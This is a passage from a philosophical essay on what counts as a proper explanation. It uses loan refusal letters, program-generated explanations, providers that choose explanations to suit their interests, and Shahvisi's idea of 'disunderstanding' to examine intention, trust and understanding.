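Gaszczyk asks when an explanation is a proper one. He borrows an idea from the philosopher Timothy Williamson, who compared assertion to a game with the rule that one must assert only what one knows. A player who breaks a rule hasn't thereby stopped playing, and a person who asserts something she doesn't know has still made an assertion, for which others can criticise her. Explaining may have a rule of this kind too. Gaszczyk puts the views of Achinstein and another philosopher, John Turri, into this form and then proposes his own:

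- Turri: explain something only if you understand it yourself by means of what you say.
- Achinstein: explain something only if you intend what you say to produce an understanding of it.
- Gaszczyk: explain something only if what you say puts your audience in a position to understand it.

Gaszczyk tests Turri's rule by imagining Stella, a university teacher who is an expert on the theory of evolution but, as a creationist, believes it is false. She thinks she owes her students the best available science, so she explains the theory accurately, and they come to understand evolution. Stella breaks Turri's rule because she doesn't understand the living world in the terms she teaches, but it is hard to fault her as an explainer.

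Gaszczyk concludes that Stella is insincere but that her explanation is still proper. He rejects the defence that she is sincere because she silently adds "according to the theory" to each sentence. Her students can't hear the addition and will naturally assume that she believes what she tells them.

His own rule concerns whether the explainer puts the audience in a position to understand. An expert can break it by misjudging what her students already know, while someone who understands the subject less well may satisfy it. The rule doesn't require anyone to learn. If all the students secretly put on headphones, the teacher has still put them in a position to understand.

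### Two lenders and one letter

Suppose two lenders use the same formula and refuse applicants with identical finances. Both send the same accurate letter, with figures showing how income and debts made up the score. One lender wants its applicants to know why it refused them. The other sends the figures because it has noticed that people who receive them complain less, and it doesn't care whether applicants understand them.

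By Achinstein's definition, the candid lender explains its refusal and the soothing lender only placates its customer. This sounds odd, since the applicants hold identical letters and can draw identical conclusions from them. Both would be equally good at predicting the lender's decision on changed applications.

The letter itself satisfies Gaszczyk's rule because it puts both applicants in a position to understand. But he also seems to require some intention for an utterance to count as explaining. He discusses a teacher who reads a textbook aloud without understanding it. Her class may learn from it, but she arguably performs no illocutionary act and merely utters sentences.

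The soothing lender isn't quite like this teacher, because it wants its customer to take the letter as an explanation. Gaszczyk also accepts that people often perform several acts with one utterance. If the lender expects understanding to calm its customer, it intends both to explain and to placate, and it meets Achinstein's definition as well. It fails to explain in Achinstein's sense only if her understanding plays no part in the plan.

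The table separates the act of explaining from its effect on the audience. Its entries are based on the assumptions that the lender who wants to soothe applicants does not care whether they understand, and that applicants who read the letter with the figures can follow it.

| What the lender does | Explains, by Achinstein's definition | Puts her in a position to understand | She understands |
|---|---|---|---|
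| Sends the figures to inform her | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sends the figures only to placate her | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sends sixty technical pages to inform her | Yes | No | No |
| Sends the figures to inform her, but she never opens the letter | Yes | Yes | No |

The lender's intention affects only the column about Achinstein's definition. A researcher can therefore test whether a letter works by giving it to applicants, and can ignore the sender's motives.

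People do care about those motives when they judge the explainer. Gaszczyk reports experiments in which he and a colleague, Krogulska, gave people stories about someone who knowingly explains something falsely, such as a teacher who presents an outdated model of the atom. Some readers learned that the speaker thought a simplification would serve the audience best, and others that the speaker wanted to deceive. Readers were more inclined to say the speaker had lied when the aim was to deceive, although the explanation was the same. The soothing lender has told no falsehood, so the result doesn't apply directly to that case, but it suggests that people can judge an explainer separately from the explanation.

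Motives also matter to an applicant who can't check the letter. Suppose that debts are the main reason for 60 per cent of refusals. The candid lender blames an applicant's debts only when they are the main reason. The soothing lender has found that people accept this reason most readily, so it blames debts every time. An applicant who knows that her lender is candid can be certain that her debts were the main reason. An applicant who knows that her lender is the soothing one has learned nothing and should stay at 60 per cent. If she can't tell which kind of lender she has and thinks both equally likely, her probability should be

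(0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.75.

The letter may be true in her case whichever lender sent it, but she has less reason to believe it. She could make up for this by checking the arithmetic, if the lender gives her the formula.

### Who explains when a program writes the text

A program often produces the letter, and it is then unclear whether the intention that counts is that of the program's designers, the organisation that uses it or the program itself. There may also be no explainer.

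When the program fills in a template, its designers are a good candidate for the explainer. Sovrano and Vitali read Achinstein as holding that someone who fills the blank in a ready-made answer doesn't explain, because they don't intend to produce understanding. This seems too strict for the letter with the figures. Somebody chose its sentences so that any refused applicant could understand her score, and that intention applies to every copy the program prints, much as a person who paints a warning sign warns everyone who later reads it.

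This reasoning fails for a chatbot. When a user asks Gemma why it gave the range of randomNum as 2 to 9, nobody at Google has seen the question or the answer. Gemma's designers may hope that its answers will generally be helpful, but they can't intend the user to recognise this particular answer as correct.

The organisation that uses the program is a better candidate for the explainer if one of its employees reads the text. A loan officer who checks a letter drafted by a language model, agrees with it and signs it has explained the refusal in the ordinary way. If nobody at the bank reads the letter, the bank is at best in the position of the teacher who reads aloud without understanding. The bank still chose to send such letters and can correct them, so it is the obvious party to hold responsible for a misleading one, whether or not it has explained anything in Achinstein's sense.

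By Achinstein's definition, a program would need intentions to explain anything, but the definition doesn't help us decide whether a language model has any. It may be more useful to ask what caused the model to produce this text rather than another. If developers reward a model for explanations that people find convincing, training will favour whatever convinces people, whether or not it improves their understanding. The model will then produce explanations like the soothing lender's, even if it has no intentions. Rewarding explanations for how well they help readers predict the model's behaviour would make them more like the candid lender's.

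According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, ordinary language philosophers think of explanation as something that furthers understanding between two individuals. When attribution software prints "debt: −9", the reader may be the only individual, so perhaps nobody is explaining anything. She can still learn from the number, as she would from a thermometer. That may be good enough for an engineer, but an applicant is worse off because she has nobody to ask what the number means.

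### Building the aim into software

Sovrano and Vitali think Achinstein's definition of explanation, which relies on the explainer's intention, is too abstract to program. They replace the intention with answering questions the user needs answered but hasn't asked, which a program can do. In their example, someone is asked how he is. If he says only that he is fine, he has answered the question. If he adds that he was worried about having COVID-19 but has tested negative, his reply begins to sound like an explanation.

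In one loan example, an applicant learns that a bank turned her down mainly because of too many inquiries on her accounts. An attribution method could identify this reason. She may also need to know which kinds of inquiry count and how to reduce their number, and no attribution contains that information.

A program can't know in advance what each user needs, so one program applies very general questions, such as why, how, what and when, to every topic in a collection of documents. It links the concepts in the documents, sorts the passages about each concept by the question they answer, and offers short overviews that the user can expand. A lecturer does something similar when she opens with an overview before her students know enough to ask questions.

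To test the idea, Sovrano and Vitali explained two systems, one for approving credit and one for predicting heart disease, to more than 60 people. One version presented all the information at once. An interactive version answered only how and why questions. A fuller version also answered what questions and many others, and let people type their own. The participants then answered questions about the subject. Sovrano and Vitali report that making the software better able to answer unasked questions can significantly improve people's performance, and that satisfaction tended to rise with it.

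The fuller version answered more unasked questions than the how-and-why version and also let people ask their own, so a better result with it wouldn't show which difference had helped. Still, the experiment suggests that people learn more from software that responds to what they may want to know.

This is a good quality in an explanation, but it is not the same as intending to make something understandable. The soothing lender could use the same software, anticipate its customers' questions very well, and answer first the ones that would otherwise lead to complaints.

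Tsai and Carroll (2022), in *Logic and Pragmatics in AI Explanation*, also treat explanations of AI as speech acts, but they approach them through felicity conditions, Austin's term for the conditions a speech act must meet to succeed. Their conditions include intelligibility, trustworthiness and usefulness to the user. Researchers can test intelligibility and usefulness by giving users the explanation, but trustworthiness is harder to test this way because it depends partly on what the explainer stands to gain.

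### When the explainer gains from being believed

Faye (2019), in *The Pragmatic-Rhetorical Theory of Explanation*, describes explanations as intentional acts of communication that are potentially persuasive. A doctor who explains why a patient should stop smoking hopes to persuade him, which is acceptable if her explanation is sound. But when the explainer's interests differ from the audience's, Miller remarks, the explainer may prefer a persuasive explanation to the true cause. Lakkaraju and Bastani found that misleading explanations can increase people's trust in a model.

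Conflicting interests also affect what people may conclude from an omission. Because Alice wanted Bob's apology to go well, he could infer from her not mentioning the forgotten birthday that it hadn't affected Charlie's mood. Suppose instead that she would enjoy watching him apologise for the wrong thing. Bob's lateness contributed to Charlie's mood whether or not the birthday did, so she can truthfully blame the lateness in either case. If Bob knows this, he learns nothing about the birthday from her answer and can still only guess whether it mattered.

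In Harding and colleagues' account, the explainer's intention affects what a listener can learn. If a bank doesn't mention an applicant's income and she takes this to mean that her income was fine, she is relying on the bank's goodwill.

Bordt and colleagues argued in 2022 that post-hoc explanations fail when the provider stands to gain from what the explanation shows. The many methods for producing these explanations often give different results, and no agreed fact about the model determines which result is right, so the provider can choose whichever suits it.

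The choice of a baseline for the refused applicant's Shapley values shows how this could happen, since two baselines can give different attributions that are both correct. A bank criticised for penalising people in debt would compare her with its average applicant, who owes as much as she does, so that her debts contribute nothing. A bank that also sells debt-consolidation loans would compare her with an imaginary person with no income or debts, so that her debts look like the only thing against her.

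The more explanations a provider can choose from, the easier it is to find one that suits its interests. Suppose each combination of method and baseline has a 20 per cent chance of giving a result that suits a bank, independently of the others. With ten combinations, the chance that at least one will suit the bank is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 per cent.

A possible reply is that outsiders can test the provider's claims. If a bank writes to an applicant that debts of $40,000 would have been low enough, an inspector can submit the same application with debts of $40,000 and see whether the bank approves it. Such checks quickly expose a bank that often makes false claims. If one letter in ten is false, an inspector who checks 29 letters at random has about a 95 per cent chance of finding a false one.

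But this wouldn't expose a bank that only selects among true explanations, because each of them would pass. A regulator could deal with selection by fixing the method and the baseline in advance, so that the bank can't choose them after seeing the result. The bank might still design its model with the prescribed method in mind.

Auditors with access to the model and the data can recalculate the attributions with other baselines, see what the bank left out, and look for patterns across thousands of applicants that no single letter would reveal. The Viennese expert's list in CK's case, which included the scores the same rule had given in other cases, would have given one person a little of this access. But applicants who rely on auditors have to trust them, and auditors have had uneven success with explanations themselves.

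These replies partly concede the argument. An inspector who can query the model and an auditor who can open it hardly need the bank's explanation, and their testing is what protects the applicant. Even between opponents, though, the explanation has one important use, since it can commit the bank to a claim that others can check. For example, a single test can disprove the claim that debts of $40,000 would have been low enough, whereas "we considered your debts" commits the bank to almost nothing.

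### Refusing to understand

The audience can also affect whether an explanation succeeds. For Shahvisi, a successful explanation changes what the explainee takes for granted, and the explainee must go along with the change and show that she has, for instance by saying "I see" and asking nothing further. Shahvisi thinks the explainee is sometimes right to refuse. Shahvisi's cases are about how people treat one another, and she doesn't apply them to AI systems.

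One example comes from the television programme *The Apprentice* in 2017, when a team of women was planning to sell burgers in London's financial district. One of them said the sellers should be attractive because men dominate the sector. The businesswoman Karren Brady, who was listening, asked what she meant. The contestant hinted at it, and Brady replied that she didn't know what the contestant was saying. Everyone knew that Brady did understand. But explaining further would have meant stating the sexist assumption openly, and the group fell silent.

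An explainee can pretend that an explanation hasn't worked, so that the explainer has to keep explaining until they reveal the assumption behind it. Shahvisi calls this tactic "disunderstanding", from "deliberate" and "misunderstanding".

Shahvisi builds on the philosopher Gaile Pohlhaus Jr.'s discussion of a more serious case, described by the legal scholar Patricia Williams. In the 1980s, many New York shops installed buzzers so that staff could choose whom to let in, and they often kept Black people out. White writers publicly urged Black people to put themselves in the shopkeepers' shoes. Williams had thought of herself as an ordinary customer, so being kept out of a shop surprised her. The writers' explanation would have removed that surprise by getting her to accept that she, and Black people in general, looked dangerous. Shahvisi argues that by accepting it, Williams would have helped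 spread a falsehood about herself and found it harder to object the next time.

An onlooker could disunderstand the shopkeeper by asking why he kept the woman out. If he answers that the buzzer keeps customers safe, the onlooker can ask what made her seem unsafe, and then what he saw in such a brief glance. The shopkeeper may realise where this is leading and withdraw. He may instead get angry or cheerfully state his prejudice, in which case Shahvisi hopes that others listening will learn something.

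She connects such cases with what she calls explanatory injustice, which combines two kinds of injustice described by the philosopher Miranda Fricker. In testimonial injustice, prejudice leads people to believe a speaker less than they should. In hermeneutical injustice, a group lacks shared concepts for its own experience. Before the term "sexual harassment" came into use in the 1970s, for example, women struggled to describe what happened to them at work. People with more power and credibility therefore supply most of the explanations in circulation, including explanations of people with less.

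Shahvisi thinks disunderstanding has limits. If a student makes a bluntly racist comment in class, the teacher should call it racist, because drawing out his assumptions would leave other students unsure where she stands. Disunderstanding can also be dangerous for the people with the most reason to use it, and they are more likely to appear genuinely confused. Shahvisi therefore wants people in safer positions to use it.

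Others could turn the tactic against true explanations. Shahvisi mentions listeners who pretend not to follow a person's account of her own mistreatment in order to discredit her. She doubts that such misuse of disunderstanding would succeed, because oppressive remarks tend to rest on unstated assumptions in a way that replies to them do not. This seems too hopeful. As she notes, the answer to any why-question can be met with another, so a determined listener can wear down an honest explainer as well as a prejudiced one. Whether refusing to understand is justified depends on what is wrong with the explanation, and the listener can be mistaken about that.

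An onlooker who says that the shopkeeper kept Williams out because he believed Black people were dangerous has given a good explanation, since it shows why the event was to be expected without asking anyone to share the belief. The shopkeeper's own explanation presents the belief as a fact, and that is the one to reject. Similarly, in Kim's example, a bank finds that its program has learned to connect African American names with poorer areas and lower repayment. The mortgage applicant it turned down can accept this as an account of what the program did without accepting it as a reason for turning him down.
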